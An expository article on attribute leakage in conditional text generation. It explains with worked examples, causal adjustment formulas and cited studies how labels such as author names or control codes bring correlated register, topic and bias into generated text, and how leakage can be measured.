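# How conditioning a generative model on one label changes other, correlated attributes

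## What a label tells a generative model

A generative language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to any text and can write new text by drawing on those probabilities. It works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A sampling procedure picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The probability of a whole text x is the product of these next-token probabilities:

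p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂|x₁) · … · p(xₙ|x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Training adjusts the model's parameters using a large body of existing text. At each position, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually follows. The penalty is close to zero when that probability is near 1 and grows large as the probability approaches 0.

Users mostly want text with some particular property, such as a certain author's hand or a five-star verdict, and they state the property through a label. Generating text given a label is conditioning, and the feature that the user asks for through the label is the target attribute. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, a paper on an early labelled model from Salesforce, write the conditional version as the same product with the label added to every term:

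p(x|a) = p(x₁|a) · p(x₂|x₁, a) · … · p(xₙ|x₁, …, xₙ₋₁, a)

The training penalty changes in the same way. For all the texts that carry label a, the average penalty splits into two parts. One is the entropy of those texts, their inherent unpredictability, which no model can reduce. The other is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch between the model's distribution and that of the texts, and it reaches zero only when the two agree. With enough data and a large enough model, training therefore pushes towards the conditional distribution p(x|a): the texts x found where the label a is observed, with everything that usually accompanies it. (The texts that would result if someone set the label independently of its causes can be quite different.)

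If an author's name appears mostly above journal papers, the text that follows it in the training data is mostly abstracts, citations and hedged claims, and a model trained on that data learns to associate the name with all of them. A user who asks for a wedding speech by this author may get one with citations and hedged claims. This academic tone is a register, the kind of language suited to a setting. It is also a correlated attribute, a feature that occurs with the target attribute more or less often than chance in the training data. When conditioning on the name changes the register and the user did not ask for that, the change is called attribute leakage.

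Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation*, put the difficulty into a formula. They give each author a a distribution C_a over contents c, for what the author tends to write about, and a distribution S_a(t|c) over texts t, for how the author expresses a given content. What anyone can observe is the mixture:

T_a(t) = ∫ S_a(t|c) dC_a(c)

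A model that reproduces T_a exactly has met its training objective, but it will still write about the author's usual subjects when it imitates the author's sentences. Register doesn't fit neatly into either half of the formula, because it is a way of writing that often depends on where the text will appear.

### Four ways to supply a label

A control code is a token or short text placed before a document, during both training and generation, to state one of the document's attributes. In training, the code appears before thousands of documents, and the model learns what tends to follow it.

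Prompting a model to imitate an author takes no special training. The user names the author or pastes in a sample of the author's writing. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, tested six commercial models this way because they expect impostors to prefer cheap methods that take little skill. A pasted product review gives the model information about the product as well as the author's voice, so researchers who want to measure voice alone have to keep the subject constant. In *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025), each prompt combines samples of an author's writing with a summary of what the new text should contain. One of the test sets in *Steering Large Language Models with Register Analysis for Arbitrary Style Transfer* (2025) consists of authors whose 16 posts all come from a single subreddit, a Reddit forum devoted to one topic.

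Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a smaller set of texts. If the set contains only one author's papers, the choice of texts serves as the label, and it selects for the genre as well as the author. Wang and colleagues instead fine-tune on texts by many authors together, training the model to produce each passage from its author's name.

Guidance is a sampling method that strengthens a label's influence beyond ordinary conditioning. For example, *Topical Language Generation using Transformers* (Zandie and Mahoor, 2021) raises each candidate token's score according to how strongly the token indicates the chosen topic, with a weight that the user can increase.

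### From review labels to control codes

Before 2017, researchers had conditioned dialogue on the speaker's identity and English-to-German translation on politeness, one aspect at a time. In *Controlling Linguistic Style Aspects in Neural Language Generation*, Ficler and Goldberg (2017) conditioned a recurrent network on six labels at once: theme, sentiment, length, and whether the sentence was descriptive, personal or professional. They trained it on about 2.77 million sentences from film reviews on Rotten Tomatoes.

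Ficler and Goldberg based these labels on either the text of a sentence or the identity of its writer. They labeled a sentence personal if it contained "I" or "my", and descriptive if at least 35% of its words were adjectives. They labeled it professional if its writer was a professional critic or one of the site's "super-reviewers". Because the professional label depends on who wrote the review, it reflects anything critics do differently from the public, including which films they discuss and how they grade them.

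Ficler and Goldberg tested how much the model had learned from each label by flipping it to the wrong value and measuring perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each step. Perplexity was 23.3 with correct labels, 27.5 with a wrong "personal" label, and 25 with a wrong "professional" label. The model had therefore learned less from the "professional" label, which is about who wrote the text, than from the "personal" label, which is about pronouns.

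They also tested a pairing that the model had never seen, by removing all 75,421 sentences that were both personal and about the plot, retraining the model, and asking it for that combination. Every generated sentence contained a personal pronoun, and 82.4% were about the plot, compared with 97.8% for a model trained on all the data. The model could therefore combine the two labels, but it followed the plot label less reliably. The test was a favourable one because the model had seen several hundred thousand sentences with each label separately, and simple word lists decided whether a sentence was about the plot. An academic author writing informally is a harder example of a rare combination, a pairing of attribute values that the training data seldom contains.

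Later systems used labels that already came with the text. In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) built Grover, a transformer that writes news articles from a website name, a date, a list of authors and a headline. They relied on the correlation between website and style, describing the website as "indirectly marking the style" of the article. Conditioning on these fields lowered perplexity on the article body by 0.6 to 0.9 points.

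CTRL made the practice general. Keskar and colleagues trained a model of 1.63 billion parameters on 140 GB of text and put a code for the source of the text at the start of every training sequence. "Wikipedia" stood for the English encyclopedia, "Books" for the free library Project Gutenberg, "Reviews" for Amazon product reviews, and several dozen further codes each stood for one subreddit. Nobody had to annotate anything. (Web addresses served as codes too.)

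The code changes the plot of the story as well as its style. Given the opening "My neighbor is", the model under the "Relationships" code continues with a complaint about neighbours who have started behaving badly, while under "Legal" the neighbour is threatening to sue over the use of a swimming pool. Keskar and colleagues present this variation as predictable, and it is for a user who wants a legal question.

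### The "Opinion" code

In CTRL, the code "Opinion" stood for one subreddit, r/changemyview, rather than for opinion writing in general. People there post a view they hold and invite others to argue them out of it. Another subreddit, r/unpopularopinion, fits the word at least as well but got the code "Notion". A user who typed "Opinion" was therefore in effect asking for a post from r/changemyview, with the subjects its members like to argue about and how they argue.

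Keskar and colleagues could check such associations by using the model to infer a text's source. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a code c given a text x, p(c|x), is proportional to p(x|c)p(c), so with equal prior weight on every code the model can rank the sources a sentence most probably came from. For "Global warming is a real phenomenon." r/changemyview came second, behind a general collection of web pages. For "Global warming is a lie." the top three were r/unpopularopinion, r/conspiracy and r/science. Even leaving off the full stop changes the ranking. Keskar and colleagues write that the model learns correlations between cultural associations and sources, and does not distinguish right associations from wrong ones.

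A label can also bring in the layout of the training text. The Reddit data included each post's title, text and score. When Zandie and Mahoor asked CTRL for text on politics beginning "The issue is", it wrote one sentence about Obama, followed by a score of 6, a new title, a note that the post had also appeared in another forum, and more text. They attribute this to the labelled text that CTRL learned from. In this case, it is hard to argue that the user wanted this formatting.

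*BOLD* (Dhamala, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) compared tone on a larger scale. It had several models complete 23,679 sentence openings from Wikipedia. One model, CTRL, completed them under three codes: "Wikipedia", "Opinion" and "Thoughts", which stood for r/showerthoughts, a forum for passing observations. Only the code varied between the CTRL runs. One measure was regard, a classifier's judgement of whether a text is positive or negative towards the person it describes. The table gives the share of completions judged positive before the slash and the share judged negative after it.

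| Code | Male actors | Female actors | African Americans | European Americans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 35.9% / 7.3% | 29.3% / 5.4% | 21.8% / 25.0% | 22.5% / 25.1% |
| Opinion | 26.5% / 10.8% | 16.2% / 8.5% | 12.0% / 34.1% | 12.1% / 33.2% |
| Thoughts | 35.1% / 8.8% | 27.6% / 6.7% | 10.5% / 32.0% | 10.5% / 31.8% |

Under "Opinion", completions were less often positive and more often negative about all four groups. For sentiment, however, both forum codes produced more text that was clearly positive and more that was clearly negative than the other models in the comparison. Toxic language appeared in less than half a percent of texts throughout, but it was more frequent under the forum codes than under "Wikipedia". Dhamala and colleagues suggest this could be because the forum codes come from social media, where people voice opinions.

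Gender is an exception. Dhamala and colleagues include it among the measures on which "Opinion" is more extreme than "Wikipedia", but in their counts for completions about professions, "Wikipedia" is more extreme. By their main word-based measure, about 9% of those completions leaned male or female under "Wikipedia", and less than 7% did under "Opinion".

Some of this change is to be expected from a request for an opinion, since opinions usually express stronger feelings, both positive and negative, than an encyclopedia does. The fall in positive regard for African Americans from 21.8% to 12.0% is harder to explain that way, and looks more like a reflection of how people write on a particular forum. The size of the gap is less certain than its direction, because all the openings came from Wikipedia, which suits one code much better than the others, and automatic classifiers did the scoring.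 The sentiment classifier's scores correlated moderately with human ratings, at 0.52.

### Other meanings of "leakage"

Security researchers use "leakage" to mean that a model repeats private data it saw in training, such as a passage, a telephone number or a medical record. Attribute leakage does not require copying. A wedding speech with invented citations shows the author's academic register even if every sentence is new. Wang and colleagues treat copying as a separate fault, and say a good imitation should match the author's style, convey the content the user specified and avoid reproducing training text. Copying can also be mistaken for good imitation. Of the six models Gupta and Ishihara tested, all available in January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro came closest to its target authors, but they found that it reused sentences and phrases from the sample texts far more than human authors repeat themselves.

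In model evaluation, leakage usually means that test material appears in the training data, so that a score reflects memorization. To guard against this, Zellers and colleagues trained Grover on news from December 2016 to March 2019 and tested it on articles from April 2019. Splitting the data by date does not prevent attribute leakage, because the April articles pair the same websites with the same house styles.

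A model can also fail to follow the label. When Ficler and Goldberg showed people pairs of generated sentences, one "professional" and one not, a majority vote picked out the professional one in 72.1% of pairs. In many of the remaining pairs, either sentence could have come from either kind of reviewer. The label had too little effect in those pairs, unlike in attribute leakage, where it has effects that nobody requested. Current models fail in this way too. For most of the six that Gupta and Ishihara tested, the generated reviews differed considerably from the target author's own in a statistical comparison of style, and showed the model's own habits of wording.

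One text can miss the target attribute and still include a correlated one, as when a model misses an author's rhythm entirely but supplies the reference list. To detect both faults, a test has to score the two attributes separately, much as Ficler and Goldberg checked the same sentences once for pronouns and once for plot.

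## Observing a label and setting it

Suppose that two authors, A and B, wrote 500 texts each, and that a model has only these 1,000 texts to learn from. Most of A's are academic and most of B's are informal:

| | Academic | Informal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author A | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Author B | 50 | 450 | 500 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

With the author's name as a control code, the model learns the conditional distribution p(x|a). A model that matches the corpus exactly writes academically 90% of the time for A and 10% of the time for B. This leak is a result of correct training, which penalizes a model more if it divides its output under A's name evenly between the registers. For the choice of register alone, that model's average penalty would be 0.69 (using natural logarithms), compared with 0.33 for the model that leaks.

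A user who types A's name may want to know how a piece would read if A wrote it. But the conditional distribution describes the pieces that A did write, and A's reasons for writing them may also have shaped the text.

### How the texts got their authors

Whether observing a label differs from setting it depends on how the corpus was produced. For example, an editor might first decide whether each piece will be academic or informal, with equal numbers of each, and then pick a writer. If the editor gives nine in ten academic pieces to A and nine in ten informal pieces to B, the corpus will have exactly the numbers in the table.

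In the causal graph of this arrangement, arrows run from register to author, from register to text, and from author to text. The first arrow exists because the editor chose the writer based on the register. Register is therefore a confounder, a common cause of the author label and the text that makes them correlated beyond the label's own effect.

*Causal diagrams for empirical research* (Pearl, 1995) gave such graphs an exact meaning. Each variable has an equation that computes it from the variables with arrows into it, plus its own random disturbance. Setting a variable means replacing its equation with the chosen value and leaving every other equation unchanged. If someone sets the author to A, the editor's rule for picking writers no longer applies and A writes everything. The editor still decides that half the pieces will be academic, and A still writes each kind the way A writes it.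 The interventional distribution, p(x|do(a)), is the distribution of texts that would result if the label were set independently of its causes.

In Pearl's opening example, researchers want to know how much a soil fumigant raises oat yields, but the farmers insist on choosing which plots to fumigate, and their choice depends on how many eelworms they had last year. Comparing treated and untreated plots therefore mixes the effect of the fumigant with the effect of the worms. Pearl notes that this happens "regardless of sample size". For the same reason, conditioning even a perfect language model on one label also changes correlated attributes.

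### Deriving the adjustment

Write z for the register. In the corpus as the editor produced it, the joint probability of a register, an author and a text is

p(z, a, x) = p(z) · p(a|z) · p(x|a, z)

To condition on the author, divide by p(a) and sum over the registers. By Bayes' rule p(z) · p(a|z) / p(a) equals p(z|a), so

p(x|a) = Σ_z p(x|a, z) · p(z|a)

To set the author, strike out the factor p(a|z), because the editor no longer chooses, and then sum:

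p(x|do(a)) = Σ_z p(x|a, z) · p(z)

This last formula is backdoor adjustment. Both sums combine A's academic writing and A's informal writing, but with different weights. Conditioning on A weights them by how often A wrote in each register (0.9 and 0.1), while setting A weights them by how common each register is in the whole corpus (0.5 and 0.5). If every piece comes out in the register it was commissioned in, conditioning on A gives 90% academic text and setting A gives 50%.

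Back-door adjustment is named for paths that enter the label through an arrow pointing at it, such as the path from author back to register and on to text. Under Pearl's criterion, the variables adjusted for must block every such path, and none of them may be an effect of the label. If A's texts are academic because A trained as a scholar, then register is an effect of the author. In that case, adjusting for register is wrong, and setting the author to A leaves the share at 90%.

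Hu and Li (2022), in *A Causal Lens for Controllable Text Generation*, proposed p(x|do(a)) as the goal for text generators that take an attribute as input. If the attribute is the sentiment of a restaurant review, for instance, the restaurant's popularity could affect both the sentiment and what the reviewer writes about. They also note that p(x|do(a)) equals p(x|a) in randomized data. If the editor had tossed a coin to pick each writer, about half of A's texts would have been academic, p(z|a) would equal p(z), and ordinary training would have been enough.

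The 50%, however, describes the whole corpus rather than A. Suppose B had written 4,500 texts, of which 450 were academic. Academic texts would then make up 900 of the corpus's 5,000 texts, or 18%. Conditioning on A would still give 90%, but setting A would now give 18%, even though A's texts are the same. The interventional distribution therefore depends on a reference population of texts, which people usually choose without noticing.

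### Women with mustaches

*CausalGAN* (Kocaoglu, Snyder and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with pictures of faces. It uses generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes images and another is trained to tell them from real ones. The networks were trained on CelebA, a collection of labelled photographs of faces. One part of the system samples a set of labels from a causal graph in which sex is a cause of having a mustache, and the other part generates a face to fit those labels.

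To condition on a mustache, the system draws many sets of labels and discards those without a mustache. Nearly all the remaining sets are labeled male, because the data contain no women with mustaches, and the sample images show only men. To set the mustache label, the system fixes it and draws the sex label as usual. Men make up 42% of the dataset, so 42% of these draws are male, and the images show both men and women with mustaches.

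The gap between observing a label and setting it is smaller when the correlation is weaker. In CelebA, 48% of all faces are smiling, and the share rises to 76% among faces whose mouth is slightly open. In the graph that Kocaoglu and colleagues used, smiling causes the mouth to open, so setting the mouth label should leave the share of smiling faces at 48%. They concede that the ten images they print of each kind are too few to show the difference.

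The direction of the arrows matters too, because a change to a cause passes on to its effects. Setting sex to female in this graph should therefore give women without mustaches. Kocaoglu and colleagues assumed the graph instead of learning it, and one of their tests shows that the data alone could have done little to identify it. They trained the label generator on a graph with every possible arrow, and again with all of the arrows reversed. Both versions came to fit the distribution of labels almost perfectly. They warn that a model with wrong arrows will still give correct conditional distributions but incorrect interventional ones.

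Newer image generators have the same limitation. Chen, Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *A Causal Bootstrap for Diverse Image Generation Under Unobserved Confounding*, trained three common kinds of generator, including a diffusion model, which makes an image by removing noise step by step. The training images showed the digits 0 and 1 on green or blue backgrounds, and a hidden variable influenced both digit and colour. When asked for a digit, all three generators kept the colour bias of the training data. Chen and colleagues also stress that setting the digit need not make it independent of colour, since the digit may itself affect colour. Likewise, if the gap between authors A and B comes partly from the editor's choices and partly from their own habits, setting the name should remove only the part due to the editor.

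### What the adjustment needs

Sakurai and Yamanishi (2026), in *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in Conditional Diffusion Models via Doubly Robust Target Correction*, want a generator that lets users control the label and other attributes independently. They define its target distribution as p(label) · p(attribute). In the two-author example, this would mean 250 texts in every cell of the table. They assume that the recorded attributes include everything that influences both label and output, and that every combination of label and attribute has a probability above zero.

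The first assumption fails if the editor also sends long pieces to A and nobody has recorded length. Even after adjusting for register, A's name then remains correlated with length for reasons unrelated to A. When researchers cannot measure a confounder, they can sometimes use a proxy, a measurable variable that carries information about it. Hu and Li suggest the type of food as a proxy for whatever makes a restaurant popular. For the two authors, the place of publication could be a proxy, since journals print mostly academic prose.

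A proxy does only part of the job, though. Suppose the place of publication indicates the register correctly for 90% of texts, whoever wrote them. Among A's texts from academic venues, about 99% are really academic, and among A's texts from informal venues, 50% are. Half of all texts come from each kind of venue, so putting the venue into the adjustment formula as if it were the register gives 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.50, or about 74% academic text for A. The correct answer is 50%, and no adjustment at all gives 90%. A proxy that is right nine times in ten has therefore removed only about two fifths of the excess. (Hu and Li use the proxy to infer a hidden confounder, which is more ambitious than plugging it in directly.)

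A violation of the requirement that every combination occurs is harder to repair. Suppose A had written 500 academic texts and no informal ones. The adjustment formula still gives A's informal writing a weight of one half, but computing p(x|A, informal) from the data now means dividing zero by zero. Pearl defines a causal effect as identifiable only when it can be computed from distributions in which every combination has positive probability. *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective* (2014) also assumes such positivity conditions throughout, so that the conditional probabilities are well defined.

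If a user asks for informal text by this A, the model could write B's informal prose under A's name, or A's academic sentences with contractions added. Both behaviours fit the training data equally well because the data contain no such text, so the outcome depends on the model's architecture and on how its training went. For example, the guarantee that Kocaoglu and colleagues prove for the full CausalGAN system requires every label combination to occur, and they acknowledge that CelebA has no women with mustaches. Their generator still produced images of them, as long as they did not train it for very long.

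Viewers can judge those pictures because they know what a mustache looks like and can imagine one on any face, but nobody knows how an author who never wrote informally would have done so. Ficler and Goldberg removed one pairing of labels from a model's training data, and the model could still write film reviews that fit both labels. Their test was closer to the mustache case because they could check with a word list whether the model had followed each label.

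Rare combinations cause a milder form of the same problem. In the original corpus A wrote 50 informal texts, so the formula is defined, but those 50 get as much total weight as the 450 academic ones, and each informal text therefore counts nine times as much as each academic text. If a dozen of the 50 happen to be about a divorce, about an eighth of everything the adjusted model writes as A will also be about a divorce.

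### Naming the register as well

The interventional distribution would not suit the user who wants a wedding speech by A either, because half of the speeches would be academic. This user wants A's informal writing, p(x|A, informal), and the simplest way to get it is to name both attributes.

Once the register z is given, observing the author a and setting the author give the same distribution over x. *Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions* (2012) restates a rule of Pearl's that allows do(a) to be replaced with a whenever conditioning on the observed variables blocks every back-door path. The only such path here runs through the register, so p(x|do(a), z) = p(x|a, z). The user therefore doesn't need to know p(z) or choose a reference population.

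Someone must still have labelled the register of the training texts, or the model must have learned from elsewhere what "informal" means. A must also have written some informal texts, as backdoor adjustment also requires. Any attribute the user leaves out still correlates with the name. If A's informal texts are mostly about cricket, the speeches will be too. Specifying every attribute soon becomes impractical, because ten attributes with two values each make 1,024 combinations, more than there are texts in the corpus.

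Current models also don't keep separate requests as independent as the formula does. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) asked language models to change properties such as reading difficulty and formality, and measured how much other properties changed. Side effects were severe in every model tested, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B. More detailed instructions helped only slightly, as did telling the models what not to change. These were large general-purpose models from 2024 and 2025, and later ones may do better, but the result is a reason to check whether naming the register has worked.

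### Measuring leakage

For two authors and one correlated attribute, a simple measure of leakage is the share of academic text the model generates for A minus the share it generates for B:

L = P(academic | A) − P(academic | B)

The tasks must be the same for both authors and must not dictate the register, since otherwise the tasks themselves could produce a difference. The result for the two-author corpus is as follows.

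| Request | Academic share for A | Academic share for B | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author observed, p(x\|a) | 90% | 10% | 0.8 |
| Author set, p(x\|do(a)) | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Author and informal register named, p(x\|a, informal) | 0% | 0% | 0 |

A value of 0.8 means the model reproduces the correlation in its training data, and a higher value means the model exaggerates that correlation. Zero is the right goal only if the whole correlation comes from confounding. A model also scores zero if it ignores the author's name or writes academic prose for everybody. Interpreting the score therefore also requires the separate shares for A and B, and a test of whether readers or software can still tell the two authors apart.

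Hu and Li use a closely related score. They measure how often a generated text has the confounding attribute that usually goes with its label, and treat 50% as no correlation. If each author has the same number of generated texts, the match rate M and the leakage L are related by L = 2M − 1, so a match rate of 90% is a leakage of 0.8. Both scores vary by chance. If the true shares are both 50% and a researcher generates 100 texts per author, L will fall between about −0.14 and 0.14 in 95% of experiments. With 1,000 texts per author, the range shrinks to about ±0.04.

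Inspecting a model's internal features is no substitute for counting how often attributes appear in its outputs. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) compared the features that a family of language models uses for sentiment, topic and style. For each pair of attributes, it compared the 20 features most important to each. The two sets shared about one feature on average, and none in 20 of 42 comparisons. The paper cautions that changing one attribute can still shift another, because later computation can connect them and because attributes such as positive sentiment and formality naturally occur together.

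### Balanced test sets

A test set drawn at random from the corpus contains the same correlation as the training data, so leakage raises a model's score on it. If such a test set has 100 texts by A, 90 of them academic, a model that always writes in an academic register when given A's name matches the register of those 90. On a balanced test set, with the same number of texts for each combination of author and register, the same model matches only half of A's texts.

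Balanced datasets are hard to build when some combinations of attributes are very rare. Hu and Li had enough online reviews to select 13,000 in which sentiment and type of business were uncorrelated. In *FAST*, Chai, Pryzant and colleagues (2022) needed both a long and a short headline for the same news article, which newspapers don't usually provide. They used headlines written by 103 college students who hadn't seen the originals, which gave them 5,509 headlines of each length.

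### Errors in the classifier

Nobody reads thousands of generated texts to decide which are academic, so a classifier does it, and its mistakes get into the score. Suppose that it recognizes a share s of the academic texts and wrongly marks a share f of the informal ones as academic. If the true academic share is p, the measured share is s · p + f · (1 − p), which is f + (s − f) · p. Subtracting B's measured share from A's cancels the lone f and leaves

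measured L = (s − f) · true L

So if the classifier makes the same errors for both authors, it always makes leakage look smaller. Hu and Li's classifier for the type of business was 85% accurate. If a register classifier were equally accurate on academic and informal texts, s would be 0.85 and f 0.15, and a true leakage of 0.8 would be measured as 0.56. A researcher who knew s and f could recover the true value by dividing the measured leakage by s − f.

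Errors that differ between authors are worse, because they can make leakage appear where there is none. A classifier trained on the two-author corpus could easily learn to treat A's favourite words as a sign of academic prose. Suppose it recognizes every academic text but also marks 30% of A's informal texts and 5% of B's as academic. If a model writes academically half the time for each author, the classifier would label 65% of its texts for A and 52.5% of those for B as academic, a leakage of 0.125 that comes entirely from the classifier. The remedy is to train the classifier on balanced data as well. Hu and Li trained one sentiment classifier on correlated reviews and another on a large unbiased set. On a balanced test, the first reached 83% and the second 87%.

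It also helps to have people check a sample. For one of Hu and Li's comparison models, human raters put the match rate about six points below the classifier's figure on business reviews and about ten points above it on biographies. (The raters saw only 100 sentences per model from each dataset, so chance could account for some of this.)

Chai and colleagues found a larger discrepancy when they generated search advertisements in nine categories, such as price or location. According to their classifier, their method raised the share of advertisements in the requested category from 68.1% to 80.5%. Five professional judges put the figures at 52.1% and 58.4%, an improvement about half as large. Chai and colleagues had also used the classifier to choose training examples for their method, and a model trained on examples chosen by a classifier may learn the classifier's mistakes.

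### When the context overrides the label

So far the label has changed the context, as when the name A makes the model write academic prose. The same correlation can work in reverse, when an academic context makes the model write like A even though the user asked for B.

Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, explain part of this with a corpus that mixes Wikipedia and Reddit. A model without labels has to guess the source f from the text so far, and its prediction for the next token is an average over its guesses:

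p(next token | text so far) = Σ_f p(next token | text so far, f) · p(f | text so far)

A few Reddit-style sentences raise the probability that the text is from Reddit and can make the model write like Reddit from then on. In the two-author corpus, an unsigned academic opening has a 450 in 500 chance of being by A, so a model given no label should continue it as A 90% of the time. If the user supplies the label, the guess p(f | text so far) drops out of the formula, and the opening should no longer affect which author the model writes as.

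In practice it still can. Chai and colleagues trained a model to write headlines for news articles, using a control code that marked each headline as "short" or "long", with the cutoff at 55 characters. A classifier that saw only the article could predict which label its headline had 73% of the time, compared with 64% for always guessing the more common label. Longer articles tended to have longer headlines. Articles that mentioned "usa today" also tended to have long headlines, while those that mentioned "petfinder" tended to have short ones.

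Chai and colleagues then had the model write two headlines for each test article, one under the code that matched the original headline's length and one under the opposite code. The model produced the requested length 89.6% of the time with the matching code, but only 64.1% with the opposite one. An average over both codes would have hidden most of this gap. The model was small and dates from 2022, and they cite evidence that large pretrained models can learn rare combinations from few examples, so the gap may well be narrower in current systems.

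This failure differs from the 90% academic share because better training on the same data could in principle fix it. Chai and colleagues assigned the codes by measuring the headlines, so every training example obeyed its code. A model that had learned the conditional distribution perfectly would therefore follow the code for any article, which would close the gap between 89.6% and 64.1%. Better training would only bring the share of academic text under A's name closer to exactly 90%.

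## Which correlated features belong to the author

In the two-author corpus, 90% of author A's texts are academic. Whether a model is wrong to reproduce this share depends on why so many of them are academic, and the counts don't show the reason.

Researchers usually distinguish style (how a writer says something) from content (what the writer says). *Same Author or Just Same Topic?* (Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen, 2022) also separates content from topic. Two texts have the same content if they are paraphrases of each other, and the same topic if, for example, both are about hobbies. Here, an author's manner means the part of their style that stays the same when they change topic and setting.

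It is harder to decide whether register belongs to the author, because the word has two meanings. One is the setting, such as a journal or a wedding, that a writer has in mind before writing and that an editor can choose. The other is the features that suit that setting, such as citations or contractions, and a classifier detects only these.

### Why an author's texts are academic

Author and register may be correlated because a venue or an editor influences both, as when an editor sends the academic commissions to author A. In that case, intervening to set the author gives the same register shares as the whole corpus. Backdoor adjustment removes only the part of the correlation that the editor added.

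The register may instead be a consequence of A's own choices, such as training as a scholar. Setting the author then leaves the share at 90%, and adjusting for register is a mistake if the user wants to know what A would publish next. A user who asks for a wedding speech, however, has already chosen the setting on A's behalf. This user needs to know how A differs from other authors in the same setting, which causal researchers call a controlled direct effect, and holding the register fixed is then correct. (Estimating it requires that nothing unrecorded influences both the choice of setting and the text.)

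Some academic features may be part of A's own style. Suppose A qualifies every claim and defines every term, in emails as much as in papers. Setting the author label to A brings these habits into every text, and readers recognize A by them, so adjusting for register removes something the user asked for. If a classifier marks 30 of A's 50 emails as academic because of their qualifications, a researcher who trains a model on the other 20 as "A, informal" has selected the emails that sound least like A. Labelling texts by where they appeared, rather than by how they sound, avoids this.

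The 90% can also be an artefact of data collection. Suppose A wrote 450 papers and 4,050 emails, and the collectors took every paper but only 50 emails. Only 10% of A's writing is academic, so setting the author to A should give 10%. Conditioning on A's name gives 90%, and adjusting to the proportions of the corpus gives 50%, which is still too high. The right correction counts each collected email 81 times (4,050 divided by 50), which requires knowing how many emails A wrote. If the collectors took none of A's emails, weighting cannot recover the correct share.

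All four causes can affect the same author at once. Telling them apart takes information from outside the table, such as who commissioned each text, where it appeared and what else the author wrote.

### A logician, a novelist and a researcher

Suppose the training data contain only journal papers by a certain logician, and a user asks for a condolence letter as she would write it. Numbered lemmas and a reference list are journal conventions, so the letter loses nothing without them. Her care never to claim more than she knows may be her own. In the letter, it might produce a sentence like "I met your father only twice, and both times he was kind to me", which no classifier would mark as academic. Journals also require careful claims, so her papers can't show whether she would write this way to a grieving family, but her prefaces or private letters could.

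When a user asks a model to explain protein folding in a novelist's style, both the subject and the register are new to the novelist. The novelist's name is associated with characters, dialogue and family quarrels, so the model might explain folding through a biochemist with an unhappy marriage. That is leakage if the user wanted an account of protein folding. The model can keep the novelist's sentence rhythms. Comparisons are a borderline case because they carry information as well as style. For example, saying that a protein "folds like a letter" suggests that something outside the chain folds it, but many proteins fold by themselves.

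How much counts as manner also depends on how much the user specifies. In the EDITORS experiments, Wang and colleagues asked for a passage in the style of the American novelist Hamlin Garland about a stranded group working together to survive. The generated passage had two Canadians, three Americans and a narrator who was a tramp. All six of their classifiers attributed it to Garland, and the automatic judges gave it full marks for content. Under the formula that splits an author into contents and expression, everything the user leaves open counts as expression, so the Canadians are treated as part of Garland's expression. If the user had listed the group's members, the model would have had less freedom to choose them.

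A researcher who writes both papers and forum posts is the easiest case, because a user can name the register they want and the model has examples of it to follow. If a habit appears in both her papers and her posts, it is probably hers, while citations that appear only in the papers probably reflect the journals' conventions. The comparison is less clear if her topics also change with the setting, and Wegmann and colleagues note that people might write more formally about their careers than about their hobbies. If her papers are about enzymes and her posts are about cycling, a few posts about enzymes would be more informative than hundreds more about cycling. When a request neither names nor implies a setting, either register is acceptable.

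### The argument for separation

The argument that a model should separate an author's manner from everything correlated with it rests on three premises:

1. The user wants the author's manner alone.
2. Manner can be separated from register and topic.
3. The data show the author in other registers.

The first premise applies only when the user specifies the content, because many users want more than the author's manner. Someone who asks for a new story by a favourite crime writer, for example, expects it to involve a crime. Wang and colleagues therefore define two tasks. When the user gives only a name, the target is the author's whole output, including the usual subjects. When the user also specifies the content, the target is how the author would express that content. In this second task, the user's specification comes first and the author's habits fill in the rest. Few users mention register,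 but the occasion often implies it. A request for a condolence letter, for example, implies that the letter should not include a reference list.

### Can software tell manner from topic?

Most of the evidence on the second premise comes from authorship representations, which are neural networks that turn a document into a list of numbers. Researchers train them to give similar numbers to documents by the same author and dissimilar numbers to documents by different authors. Usernames serve as the labels, so nobody has to label the documents by hand. But a network could do well just by learning what each person writes about.

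Wang, Aggazzotti and colleagues (2023), in *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?*, tested how much UAR, an authorship representation, depends on topic. They trained it on Reddit comments, Amazon reviews or fan fiction, then had it rank a large collection of texts by similarity to a sample of one author's writing. Its score is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first text by the same author. If that text always ranked fourth, the score would be 0.25.

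One experiment hid content words during training and tested the networks on ordinary text. Hiding nouns barely changed the scores and sometimes raised them. Also hiding main verbs, adjectives and adverbs removed nearly half of the training text and generally lowered the scores, but not dramatically. For networks trained on fan fiction, hiding nouns improved the scores on all three kinds of text. About 35% of the nouns in fan fiction are proper nouns, compared with about 22% on Reddit, so the networks trained with nouns had probably been relying on the names of characters and places.

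They also tried the reverse, using an automatic paraphraser to change the sample's wording while keeping most of its meaning. For comparison, they ran the same test with SBERT, a general-purpose representation of meaning.

| Texts | UAR, original | UAR, paraphrased | SBERT, original | SBERT, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan fiction | 0.325 | 0.139 | 0.203 | 0.167 |
| Reddit | 0.263 | 0.026 | 0.043 | 0.026 |
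| Amazon | 0.266 | 0.025 | 0.165 | 0.069 |

Paraphrasing hurt UAR far more than it hurt SBERT. On Amazon reviews, UAR went from well ahead of SBERT to well behind it. In the final experiment, which used new tasks, SBERT was better at recognizing whether financial news articles shared a topic, and UAR was better at recognizing shared styles in a collection that included Shakespeare, the Bible, song lyrics and social media posts.

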